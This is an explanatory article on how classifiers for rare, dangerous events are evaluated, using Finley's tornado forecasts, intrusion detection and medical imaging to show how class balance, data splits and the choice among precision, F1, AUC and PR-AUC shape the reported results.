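# Evaluating classifiers for rare, dangerous events: class balance, data splits and the choice of metric

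## How a rare-event classifier is built and scored

A rare-event classifier is a program that takes data about a single case, such as an aircraft on approach, a hospital patient or a request to an AI model, and estimates whether a rare, harmful event is happening or about to happen. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give machine failure, fraud and cardiac arrest in hospital as typical uses. By their figures, cardiac arrest occurs in roughly 1–4% of adult hospital stays. A case in which the event occurs is called a positive, and every other case is a negative. The event rate, which many papers call the prevalence or the base rate, is the share of positives among the cases the classifier will be used on.

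Most classifiers produce a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is a common but arbitrary default. Lowering it catches more of the events but also sets off more false alarms, so the sensible setting depends on how harmful a missed event is compared with a false alarm. This idea predates computers. In *The Finley Affair*, a history of the first attempts to check weather forecasts, Murphy (1996) quotes a writer named Nichols, who argued in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary forecast.

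### From past cases to a reported result

Developers start by collecting past cases and labelling each with its outcome. Positives are scarce, so a model trained on this data tends to predict "no event" nearly every time. Many developers therefore rebalance the data by dropping negatives, copying positives, or making synthetic positives, often with SMOTE, a method that interpolates between real ones.

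Developers also divide the cases into three sets. The learning algorithm uses the training set to fit the model's internal parameters. The developers then use the validation set for all later decisions, including which of several models to keep, how to configure it and where to put the threshold. They use the test set only after the model and its threshold are final, to produce the figures they report. The EU's AI Act assigns the same roles. In the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are for fitting "learnable parameters", validation data for tuning the rest, and testing data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

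The test set has to be separate from the cases used to choose a model. *Validating Machine-learned Diagnostic Classifiers in Safety Critical Applications with Imbalanced Populations* (Wade, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) describes how a project to detect faults in US Army helicopter gearboxes compared about 10,000 models and kept 15 for a final round. With that many models, a few will happen to suit the particular cases used to compare them, so part of the best model's lead is due to luck. How much can be measured only on cases that played no role in the comparison. The team divided its data into training, validation and test sets with one faulty gearbox to 35 healthy ones, a ratio that came from hundreds of hours of flying.

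Some studies divide their data into two sets instead of three. Bulgakov and Turchin used 80% for training and 20% for testing. This can work if the developers choose the threshold without looking at the test cases. Other studies use cross-validation, in which each portion of the data is left out of training in turn.

The word "validation" can mislead readers, because in machine learning it refers to tuning, while in medicine and everyday speech it suggests a final check. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, reviewed 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images and found that 118 used the word for tuning alone, 74 for testing alone and 9 for both. Of the 201 papers, 68 had no held-out test data, and 20 of those 68 still used "validation" to mean testing. A good "validation result" may therefore come from the same cases the developers used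 to tune their model.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Every basic metric comes from four counts, and a set of forecasts from 1884 illustrates them well. Between March and May of that year Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Each stated whether conditions in the district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the hours ahead, usually eight. Finley was not running a program, but his yes-or-no forecasts have the same form as a classifier's alarms. Murphy pooled the results into a confusion table, which forecasters call a contingency table:

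| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 hits (true positives) | 72 false alarms (false positives) | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 misses (false negatives) | 2,680 correct negatives (true negatives) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The event rate was 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%. The labels were imperfect, as labels for rare events often are. Finley counted a tornado forecast as correct only if a funnel-shaped cloud passed within the district during the forecast period, and he conceded that his roughly 800 reporting stations could not cover the territory. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

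Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were right. Here, 28 hits plus 2,680 correct negatives, divided by 2,803 forecasts, gives 96.6%. Finley used this measure and published it by district and month, but his paper contained no table of the four counts.

Recall is the share of actual events that the forecaster or classifier caught. Finley caught 28 of 51 tornadoes, so his recall was 55%. Medical researchers call it sensitivity, and engineers often call it the true positive rate.

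Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 28 came true, so his precision was 28%. Recall has the same numerator and is easy to confuse with precision. A family in the path of a tornado cares about recall, while a town deciding whether to take the next warning seriously cares about precision.

The false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that set off an alarm. For Finley's forecasts, that is 72 of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, or 2.6%. This rate is easily confused with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that are false, or 1 minus precision. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the ratio as 72%, because 72 of Finley's 100 warnings were false. Some papers instead report specificity, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, or 97.4% here.

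The F-score combines precision and recall into one number. Its usual version, F1, is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In counts, this equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), which for Finley is 56/151, or 0.37. The formula does not use his 2,680 correct negatives. F1 weights precision and recall equally. A developer who is more concerned about misses than false alarms can use F2, which gives recall more weight and would give Finley 0.46.

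### Gilbert's reply

Two months after Finley's paper appeared, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal. *Finley's Tornado Predictions* (Halbert, 2021) reproduces the opening of his reply. Gilbert thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress, but he criticized the scoring. Finley had counted a correct "no tornado" as equal to a correct "tornado", although tornadoes were rare. Gilbert wrote that anyone could match or beat Finley's results "without any study of the meteorological record" by forecasting no tornado everywhere, every time. On Murphy's table, that policy is right 2,752 times in 2,803, or 98.2%.

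A classifier that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 1 minus the event rate. Bulgakov and Turchin point out that when the event rate is 1%, such a classifier is 99% accurate but detects nothing. Its recall and F1 are zero, and its precision is undefined because there are no alarms to divide by.

A classifier is more accurate than one that never raises an alarm only if more than half of its alarms are correct, however many events it catches. Each hit adds one correct answer relative to the silent classifier and each false alarm removes one, so the margin is hits minus false alarms. Finley's margin was 28 − 72 = −44. He did come out ahead once, in his eight-hour forecasts for May, when he predicted ten tornadoes and was right about eight. His accuracy there was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for constant "no tornado" forecasts. Murphy's monthly figures, however, support Gilbert for March,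 April and May.

Finley still gave warning of 28 tornadoes, while a constant forecast of "no tornado" would have given warning of none. Whether those 28 warnings were worth 72 false alarms depends on how much harm a false alarm does. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, the Army's General William Hazen stopped the forecasts in 1887 because he believed a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself.

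Gilbert's reply set off a search for a better single number. He first proposed dividing the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gives 28/123, or 0.23. Later that year the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce subtracted the false-alarm rate from recall and got 0.52. Researchers have since rediscovered Peirce's measure more than once, and Wade and colleagues call it informedness. Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, is the same measure on another scale and comes to 76% here. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle produced a formula whose square root is now called the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Liu and colleagues describe as informative for imbalanced data. Finley's forecasts score 0.38 on it.

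The same four counts therefore yield 0.97, 0.76, 0.52, 0.38, 0.37 or 0.23, depending on the metric, and all six are correct. Readers can calculate every score from the counts, but they usually can't recover the counts from a single score, which is ordinarily all they have. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* found that very few studies reported the four counts.

### Curves across all thresholds

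Finley's forecasts give one confusion table because he said only yes or no. A classifier with a numerical score gives a different table at each threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the results for every threshold, with recall on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that no case sets off an alarm, to the top right, where every case does. Gilbert's constant "no tornado" is in the bottom left corner, and Finley's forecasts are a single point with a false-alarm rate of 2.6% and recall of 55%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking.

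The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same range of thresholds. As the threshold falls, recall rises or stays level, while precision usually drops, though not always smoothly. When the threshold is so low that every case sets off an alarm, recall is 100% and precision equals the event rate, which would be 1.8% for Finley's districts. Random guessing also gives a precision close to the event rate at any threshold. The area under the curve, PR-AUC, therefore has no fixed chance level. Random guessing would score about 0.018 on Finley's data and 0.5 on a set with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

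### Training balance, test balance and metric

When a paper calls its data "balanced", the word may describe the training set, the test set or both. The share of positives can differ between the training set, the test set and the population, and *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (Weiss and Provost, 2011; first published in 2003) uses a separate symbol for each.

Developers can change the class balance of the training data, which affects what the model learns. Weiss and Provost tested this effect on 26 datasets, varying the rarer class from 2% to 95% of the training cases. They kept the original ratio in every test set, so any difference in the results came from the training.

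The class balance of the test data does not affect the model, but it determines the conditions that the reported figures describe. Precision in particular changes with the event rate. Developers can unintentionally test on an artificial ratio by rebalancing the whole dataset before splitting it. *Topo Goes Political* (Arun, Velayutham and colleagues, 2025), a study of controversial political posts on Reddit, reports that most earlier work on detecting controversy used artificially balanced test sets. Its own dataset kept the natural mix, with 2,112 controversial posts among 18,462. The paper also introduced an Imbalance Impact Score, which measures how far a model's performance differs between balanced and imbalanced settings.

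The best class balance for training can depend on the metric. Weiss and Provost found that the natural ratio generally did well when they judged models by error rate, and that an even ratio did well when they judged by AUC.

Developers also use metrics to set the threshold, so the choice of metric can change which cases raise an alarm. Wade and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated zombie outbreak, a stand-in for rare gearbox faults. They drew diagnostic readings for humans and zombies from two overlapping distributions, then set the threshold to maximise each metric in turn. With equal numbers of humans and zombies, every metric they tried led to a recall of about 0.96. When zombies were very rare, recall ranged from about 0.3 to 1.0 depending on the metric, and the threshold that maximised accuracy labelled nearly everybody human. For the real gearboxes, the Army's engineers already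 preferred informedness to both accuracy and F1.

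## Why a balanced test set inflates precision, accuracy and F-score

If the Signal Corps had scored Finley only on the 51 occasions with a tornado and 51 others picked at random, he would still have correctly predicted 28 tornadoes. But with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, he would have raised only one or two false alarms. His precision would have been about 95% instead of 28%, although his forecasts would have been no better.

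### The precision formula

Three quantities determine precision: the event rate *p*, the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Among *N* cases, *pN* are positive, and the classifier flags a share *r* of them, which makes *prN* hits. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are negative, and it flags a share *f* of those, which makes (1 − *p*)*fN* false alarms. Precision is hits divided by all alarms, so *N* cancels out:

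precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alarm given an event into the chance of an event given an alarm.

A classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, tested on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, gets 900 hits and 50 false alarms. Its precision is 900/950, or 95%, its accuracy is 92.5% and its F1 is 0.92. Suppose the same classifier, with the same threshold, is then used where the event occurs once in 1,000 cases. A million cases contain 1,000 positives and 999,000 negatives. The classifier still gets 900 hits, but 5% of 999,000 is 49,950 false alarms. Precision falls to 1.8% and F1 to 0.03. Staff would have to check more than 56 alarms for each real event they found.

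| Event rate | Precision | F1 | Matthews correlation | Accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 92.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 94.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 95.0% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The calculation is easier in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. An alarm multiplies the odds of an event by *r*/*f*, which is 18 for this classifier. In a balanced test set, an alarm raises the odds from 1:1 to 18:1. At one event per 1,000, it raises them from 1:999 to only 18:999. When events are rare, precision is roughly proportional to the event rate.

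Real detectors behave much as the formula predicts. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for one detector on three pools of data. In two of the pools, 100% and 82% of the cases were positive, and precision averaged 0.955. In the third, 10.5% were positive and precision was 0.183. The formula gave 0.177 for that pool, but the calculation used the recall measured there, so this was only partly a prediction.

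*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example. It describes a service that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, large waves that travel beneath the ocean surface, and sends its detections to experts for review. About one image in 20 shows such a wave. The developers did not know this when they started, so they trained and tested their classifiers on equal numbers of images with and without waves. One classifier had a precision of 0.794 at a balanced ratio and 0.192 among the images that experts reviewed in service, with the same threshold. Its recall of 0.96 and its balanced precision imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.25. At one wave in 20 images, the formula gives a precision of 0.17, so the change in event rate is enough to explain the fall.

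### Accuracy, F-score and the ranking of classifiers

Accuracy equals *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), an average of recall and specificity weighted by the size of each class. A balanced test set gives them equal weight, but when events are rare, specificity has nearly all the weight.

A balanced test set therefore overstates accuracy if recall is higher than specificity, which is common when developers set a low threshold to avoid misses. For example, the internal-wave classifier's recall and false-alarm rate imply an accuracy of about 86% on balanced data and 76% at the true rate. If specificity is higher, accuracy rises as events become rarer. In an example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.900 as the event rate fell from 50% to 0.1%, while precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008.

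A balanced test can make a classifier look too good even when its accuracy is higher at the real event rate, because a classifier that never raises an alarm is only 50% accurate on balanced data. The classifier in the table above beats that baseline by 42.5 percentage points on balanced data but is about 5 points behind it at one event per 1,000.

F1 falls along with precision, but its value also depends on which class the developers treat as positive. When *Performance metrics in machine learning* reversed the labels in one example, F1 changed from 0.727 to 0.984. At one event per 1,000, 98% of the alarms from the classifier in the table are wrong. A paper could still report an F1 of 0.97 for it, either by treating "no event" as the positive class or by averaging the F1 scores for the two classes, weighted by class size.

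*Measuring Class-Imbalance Sensitivity of Deterministic Performance Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadzadeh and Angryk, 2022) tests how strongly several metrics depend on the class ratio. For every combination of recall and specificity, it compares a metric's value on balanced data with its value on imbalanced data, then adds up the differences. Precision changed most, followed by F1, accuracy and the Heidke skill score, which weather forecasters use. Recall did not change, and neither did Peirce's measure, which is also called the true skill statistic or Youden's J.

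They also found that the differences grow more slowly as imbalance increases, and concluded that scores from highly imbalanced datasets become comparable again. That conclusion is doubtful for precision. Between event rates of 1% and 0.1%, the precision in the table falls by only 14 percentage points, but the number of alarms per real event rises from 6.5 to 56.5.

The ROC curve and the area under it (AUC) also stay the same when the event rate changes, because they depend only on recall and the false-alarm rate. PR-AUC changes with the event rate. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, showed that a change in event rate can even reverse which of two classifiers has the better F1 or PR-AUC.

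One of their hypothetical classifiers has a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001. On balanced data its F1 is 0.75, well below the 0.92 of the classifier in the table. At one event per 1,000 cases, its F1 is 0.46 and the other's is 0.03. In a million such cases, it would raise 999 false alarms instead of 49,950, but it would miss 400 events instead of 100. A hospital or an airline might prefer the classifier in the table despite its lower F1, since F1 doesn't reflect the harm a missed event does.

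*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a comparison of detectors for AI-generated images, had the same problem. If 1% of images were synthetic, a detector called AIDE-ProGAN would have a precision of 0.57, while an ensemble of detectors would have 0.13 because its false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. The main results had suggested the opposite ranking. On balanced data, the formula gives precisions of about 0.99 and 0.94, a gap that few readers would consider important.

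### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to automated alarms in the late 1990s, when companies were starting to use software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms, not missed attacks, limited these systems. He expanded the argument a year later in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

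The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how common something is when judging the evidence for it. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

He then imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the event rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, checks the alarms.

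Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic recall of 0.7, 58% would be real at the same false-alarm rate. Axelsson also considered a looser limit of 100 false alarms a day, or a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. At most two of the day's 102 alarms, about 2%, would then be real, and he expected nobody to care when the alarm went off.

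He knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will put up with. Based on research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, he thought most would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false.

The officer learns very little when such a system raises no alarm. At this event rate, 99.998% of records are harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.998% of the records it let pass.

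Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, which by his estimate meant that between 15% and 0.15% of their alarms would be real. A few came close to his requirement, including the best system in a large evaluation for the US military research agency DARPA. He suspected that this evaluation was too easy, because the attacks differed between training and testing while the ordinary network traffic apparently did not, so the detectors may have seen little harmless traffic that was unfamiliar to them.

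Axelsson conceded that the exact numbers in his argument are open to question. He assumed that there were two intrusions a day and that the software would judge every ten log records as one event. If it judged a whole day of one user's activity at a time, there would be far fewer negatives, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 might be tolerable. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without the number of cases the system will judge each day. Axelsson advised comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to catch rather than with the number of harmless events.

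### What balanced training does to scores

Balanced training data, unlike a balanced test set, changes the model's scores. A classifier that outputs probabilities learns them from its training data. If half of the training cases were positive, the scores fit a population in which half of all cases are positive, and they are much too high where events are rare.

A simple correction exists. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive equal the odds for its population multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the case itself. The evidence is the same in both settings, so only the population odds need replacing:

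corrected odds = model's odds × (true class odds / training class odds)

Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives a case a score of 0.9, which is odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The training class odds are 1, and the true class odds are 1/999 if one case in 1,000 is an event. The corrected odds are therefore 9/999, a probability of about 0.9%. The original score would have to be 0.999 for the corrected probability to reach 50%.

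Several researchers published versions of this correction at about the same time. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved it for two classes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave it for any number of classes and already called it well known. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, gave the version for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get the logarithm of the odds. The correction subtracts a constant from that logarithm, which in this example is the logarithm of 999, or 6.9. King and Zeng traced it to work by statisticians and economists in the 1970s.

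A corrected probability of 0.9% may still justify an alarm. Elkan's paper shows how to set the alarm threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed event is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and correct decisions do no harm, an alarm is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 101, or about 0.99%. The case with a score of 0.9 falls just short. A developer who applied the same threshold to the uncorrected scores would raise an alarm for every case with a score above about 0.01, and most of those cases would be at negligible risk.

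Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on neural networks trained on balanced data. It raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% on an artificial dataset in which 10% of the test cases belonged to one class, and from 67.4% to 78.3% on diabetes data with 20% positives. With a fixed threshold, though, correcting for rarer positives can only remove alarms, so some of the gain in accuracy may come with lower recall.

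They also proposed a way to estimate the true class ratio from unlabelled cases. On artificial data with a true rate of 10%, the estimate averaged 14.7%. None of their tests used a true rate below 10%, and an error of that size would be a serious problem at one event per 1,000.

The correction assumes that the model's scores are accurate probabilities for the training data, and that the cases within each class are of the same kind in training as in use. Dropping negatives at random satisfies the second assumption. SMOTE satisfies it only roughly, because its synthetic positives may not resemble real ones, so the correction is then only approximate.

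Even a perfect correction does not make the model better at telling positives from negatives, because it lowers every score but keeps the cases in the same order. As Pinelo and colleagues point out, precision at a given recall therefore stays the same, and raising the threshold to cut false alarms still usually lowers recall. Experiments are needed to find out whether rebalancing the training data improves that order.

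### When a balanced test set is sound

Recall is calculated only from the positives and the false-alarm rate only from the negatives. If the test includes a fair sample of each class, both figures also apply to the real population, however many cases of each the developers included. The developers can then use them to calculate precision at the real event rate. For example, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) scores a spam filter on a balanced test set, then recalculates precision for lower shares of spam, holding recall and the false-alarm rate fixed.

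Readers can often do the same for a paper that reports only balanced results. If the test set had equal numbers of positives and negatives, the false-alarm rate is *r* × (1 − precision) / precision. For the classifier in the table, that is 0.90 × 0.053/0.947, or 0.05. Readers can then put this rate into the precision formula to calculate precision at the event's real frequency.

The main benefit of a balanced test set is that it needs fewer labels. When one case in 1,000 is positive, developers would need to label about a million random cases to get 1,000 positives. If they can find the positives another way, such as from accident reports, a balanced set needs only 2,000 labels.

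King and Zeng made a similar case for research on war. Their data covered 303,814 pairs of countries in particular years, of which 1,042 were at war. Researchers adding a new variable could collect it for every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, saving up to 99% of the collection costs that rise with the number of pairs. King and Zeng were writing about fitting models, but a representative sample of each class works equally well for testing them.

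Researchers disagree about whether the test set should match the real event rate. Ahmadzadeh and Angryk think it should resemble the real data as closely as possible, including the scarcity of positives. In *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, Brabec and Machlica (2018) warned that dropping negatives may be reasonable in training but not in testing, where it inflates precision and F-score. They offered recalculated precision as a remedy.

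Brabec and colleagues also recommended keeping all the data and adjusting the metric, rather than discarding data to match the real ratio. They tested an image classifier on finding agama lizards, which appeared in one of every 1,000 test images, and asked how it would perform if the rate were one in 100. Applying the formula to the full set gave a single precision-recall curve. Randomly dropping negatives until the rate was one in 100 left 5,000 images, and the curves varied considerably across 30 random selections.

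Small balanced sets also contain too few negatives to measure a low false-alarm rate. Brabec and colleagues note that with 10,000 negatives and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the expected number of false alarms is only ten, so a few more or fewer change the measured rate considerably.

The problem is worse with 1,000 negatives, because the expected number of false alarms is one and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. If none appear, the measured false-alarm rate is zero and the formula gives a precision of 100% for every event rate. With a recall of 0.90, the true precision at one event per 1,000 is 47%. King and Zeng advise that it is seldom worth collecting more than two to five negatives per positive to fit a model, but testing a classifier with few false alarms may require hundreds per positive.

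The calculation also requires the real event rate, which often has to be guessed. Precision is roughly proportional to this rate, so an estimate that is twice the true rate gives about twice the true precision. Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting precision over a range of event rates instead of giving one value.

The defence of balanced test sets fails if the cases within a class are not a fair sample. King and Zeng give the example of a study that takes liver-cancer patients from a local hospital and healthy people from the general population. The two groups also differ in how readily they see a doctor. A classifier could separate them partly by signs of medical attention, and its measured recall and false-alarm rate would not apply to people who all come to the same clinic. Developers can cause a similar problem by choosing negatives that are easy to recognise.

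Precision can still fall in service after the test set's event rate has been corrected. The internal-wave service's next classifier had a precision of 0.996 on a balanced test set, 0.927 on a test set with one wave in 20 images, and 0.794 in service. The event rate cannot explain the drop from 0.927 to 0.794, since 19% of the images that experts reviewed in service contained waves, and a higher rate should have raised precision.

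The false-alarm rate instead rose from 0.34% on the test set to about 4%, by the published counts, among the reviewed images. Part of the increase may be because images with high scores were more likely to be reviewed, so the reviewed negatives tended to be those that looked most like waves. That would not explain why recall also fell, from 0.83 to 0.67. The images themselves had probably changed, and adjusting for the event rate cannot correct for that.

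## What AUC measures and how it can hide missed cases

Rebalancing a test set inflates precision and F1 but does not change AUC, which is one reason many researchers report it. AUC also needs no threshold, so developers can quote it before anyone has decided how many false alarms are acceptable. Using the classifier does require a threshold, however, and a classifier with a high AUC can miss most events at the thresholds that keep false alarms to a number its users can tolerate. It can also miss nearly every event of one dangerous kind while catching the rest.

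### An average over all false-alarm rates

AUC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) point out in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* that it is also the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally.

If the threshold is set at one negative's score, the recall is the share of positives that score above it, which is also the chance that a random positive outscores that negative. Lowering the threshold through every negative's score in turn raises the false-alarm rate from 0 to 100% in equal steps, so the average of these recalls is the AUC. That average is also the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative.

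Half of the weight in that average therefore goes to false-alarm rates above 50%, where the system would flag most harmless cases, and only a hundredth goes to rates below 1%.

Suppose the scores of negatives follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of positives follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. The score of a random positive minus the score of a random negative then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is therefore Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

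Recall at a given false-alarm rate is Φ(2 − *z*), where *z* is the threshold that this share of negatives exceeds. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, *z* is 2.33 and recall is Φ(−0.33), or 37%. The table shows results at several thresholds for a million cases, of which 1,000 are events.

| False-alarm rate | Recall | Events missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.6% | 90% | 100 | 236,000 | 0.4% |
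| 10% | 76% | 236 | 99,900 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 37% | 628 | 9,990 | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 862 | 999 | 12% |

About 94% of this classifier's AUC comes from false-alarm rates above 10%. In practice, one model for predicting go-arounds (aborted landings), discussed below with other aviation studies, had an AUC of 0.88 but detected only 22% of go-arounds (its recall).

Real scores are rarely this regular, and another classifier with the same AUC could do far better. A classifier that ranked 84% of positives above every negative, and the other 16% no better than chance, would also have an AUC of 0.92. Its recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be 84% instead of 14%.

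### How a limit on alarms causes misses

Low precision creates extra work for the staff who check the alarms, and it also leads to missed events. Suppose a service with the normal score distributions above handles 10,000 cases a day, ten of which are events, and its staff can check 100 alarms a day. At the threshold that gives 90% recall, they would receive about 2,370.

They could raise the threshold until only 100 alarms remain. The false-alarm rate would then be just under 1%, and the system would catch between three and four of the ten events. If they could check only 20 alarms, it would catch about two. Nobody would look at the other events, because they would score below the threshold.

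Keeping the threshold low would be worse. Staff who picked 100 of the 2,370 alarms at random would find an event only once every two or three days, and they might find none if they stopped trusting the alarms, as Axelsson expected.

A stricter limit on false alarms makes the system miss more events. Axelsson wanted intrusion detectors to have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and assumed they would catch 70% or more of events. At that rate, the classifier in the table would catch 1.2%.

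A developer can truthfully report an AUC of 0.92 and a recall of 90%, but the people using the system may get a recall of 37% or less. They get the 90% only if they can handle 237 alarms for every 1,000 cases.

### Dangerous cases hidden among easy ones

AUC can also be high because most positives are easy to recognise. Suppose a classifier ranks 90% of positives above every negative, but ranks the other 10%, which are the most dangerous, no better than chance. An easy positive always outscores a random negative and a dangerous one does so half the time, so the AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95.

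At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this classifier catches 90% of all events but only 1% of the dangerous ones. To catch half of the dangerous events, it would have to flag half of all negatives. Even if it ranked every dangerous event below every negative, its AUC would still be 0.90.

Neither recall at a realistic threshold nor PR-AUC would reveal this problem. Overall recall is 90%, and PR-AUC would be about 0.90 even at one event per 1,000 cases. To find the problem, evaluators have to label the dangerous cases separately and calculate their recall.

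*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a real example from chest X-rays. The paper uses "hidden stratification" to mean that a class contains unrecognised subgroups, which may affect how well a model performs. It examines a model designed to detect collapsed lungs and trained on a public collection of 112,120 images.

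A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so patients who have one are usually out of danger, but an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The researchers then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of cases. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without, and its precision was 0.90 and 0.60 respectively.

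The overall AUC was 0.87, which matched the published figure for this kind of model and gave no hint of the difference. (If all three figures used the same negatives, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the other two, or about 0.91. The discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the groups.)

An AUC of 0.77 is better than chance, so this model failed less badly than the invented classifier above. But if its scores followed equal-variance normal distributions, it would catch about 45% of the treated cases and 10% of the untreated ones at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

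A smaller gap in recall between subgroups can also matter. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 and a recall of 98.1% on 643 fractures. Recall was 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% for the 81 fractures of the femoral neck. These percentages imply that the model missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them in the femoral neck, where only 13% of all fractures occurred.

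Some differences between subgroups are harmless. On X-rays of limbs, a third model had an AUC of 0.98 for images showing surgical hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The researchers did not think the gap mattered much, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or surprising.

They describe several ways to find subgroups. Experts can list and label them in advance, but may leave out an important one. A reviewer can search the model's errors for patterns, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains, but might overlook a very rare group. Software can also sort the positives into clusters and compare their error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On the limb X-rays, clustering did not separate the known subgroups.

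Researchers still report similar failures. The mammography study *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that models were more likely to miss architectural distortion (a subtle change in the structure of breast tissue), even after accounting for breast density, race and age. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends reporting recall and specificity for each subgroup, with confidence intervals.

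That advice is hard to follow without the records needed to define the subgroups, which *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes are often incomplete or missing. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), clustering may not help if the subgroups differ in how the images were taken, because training teaches a network to ignore such details.

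### The dispute over PR-AUC

Many researchers recommend PR-AUC instead of AUC when events are rare. They often cite *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006), which warns that ROC curves can look too optimistic on such data. When there are many negatives, a large increase in the number of false alarms barely changes the false-alarm rate but can greatly reduce precision.

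Their main theorem is that, on a given dataset, if one classifier's ROC curve is at or above another's everywhere, then so is its precision-recall curve, and vice versa. AUC and PR-AUC can therefore rank the two classifiers differently only if the curves cross.

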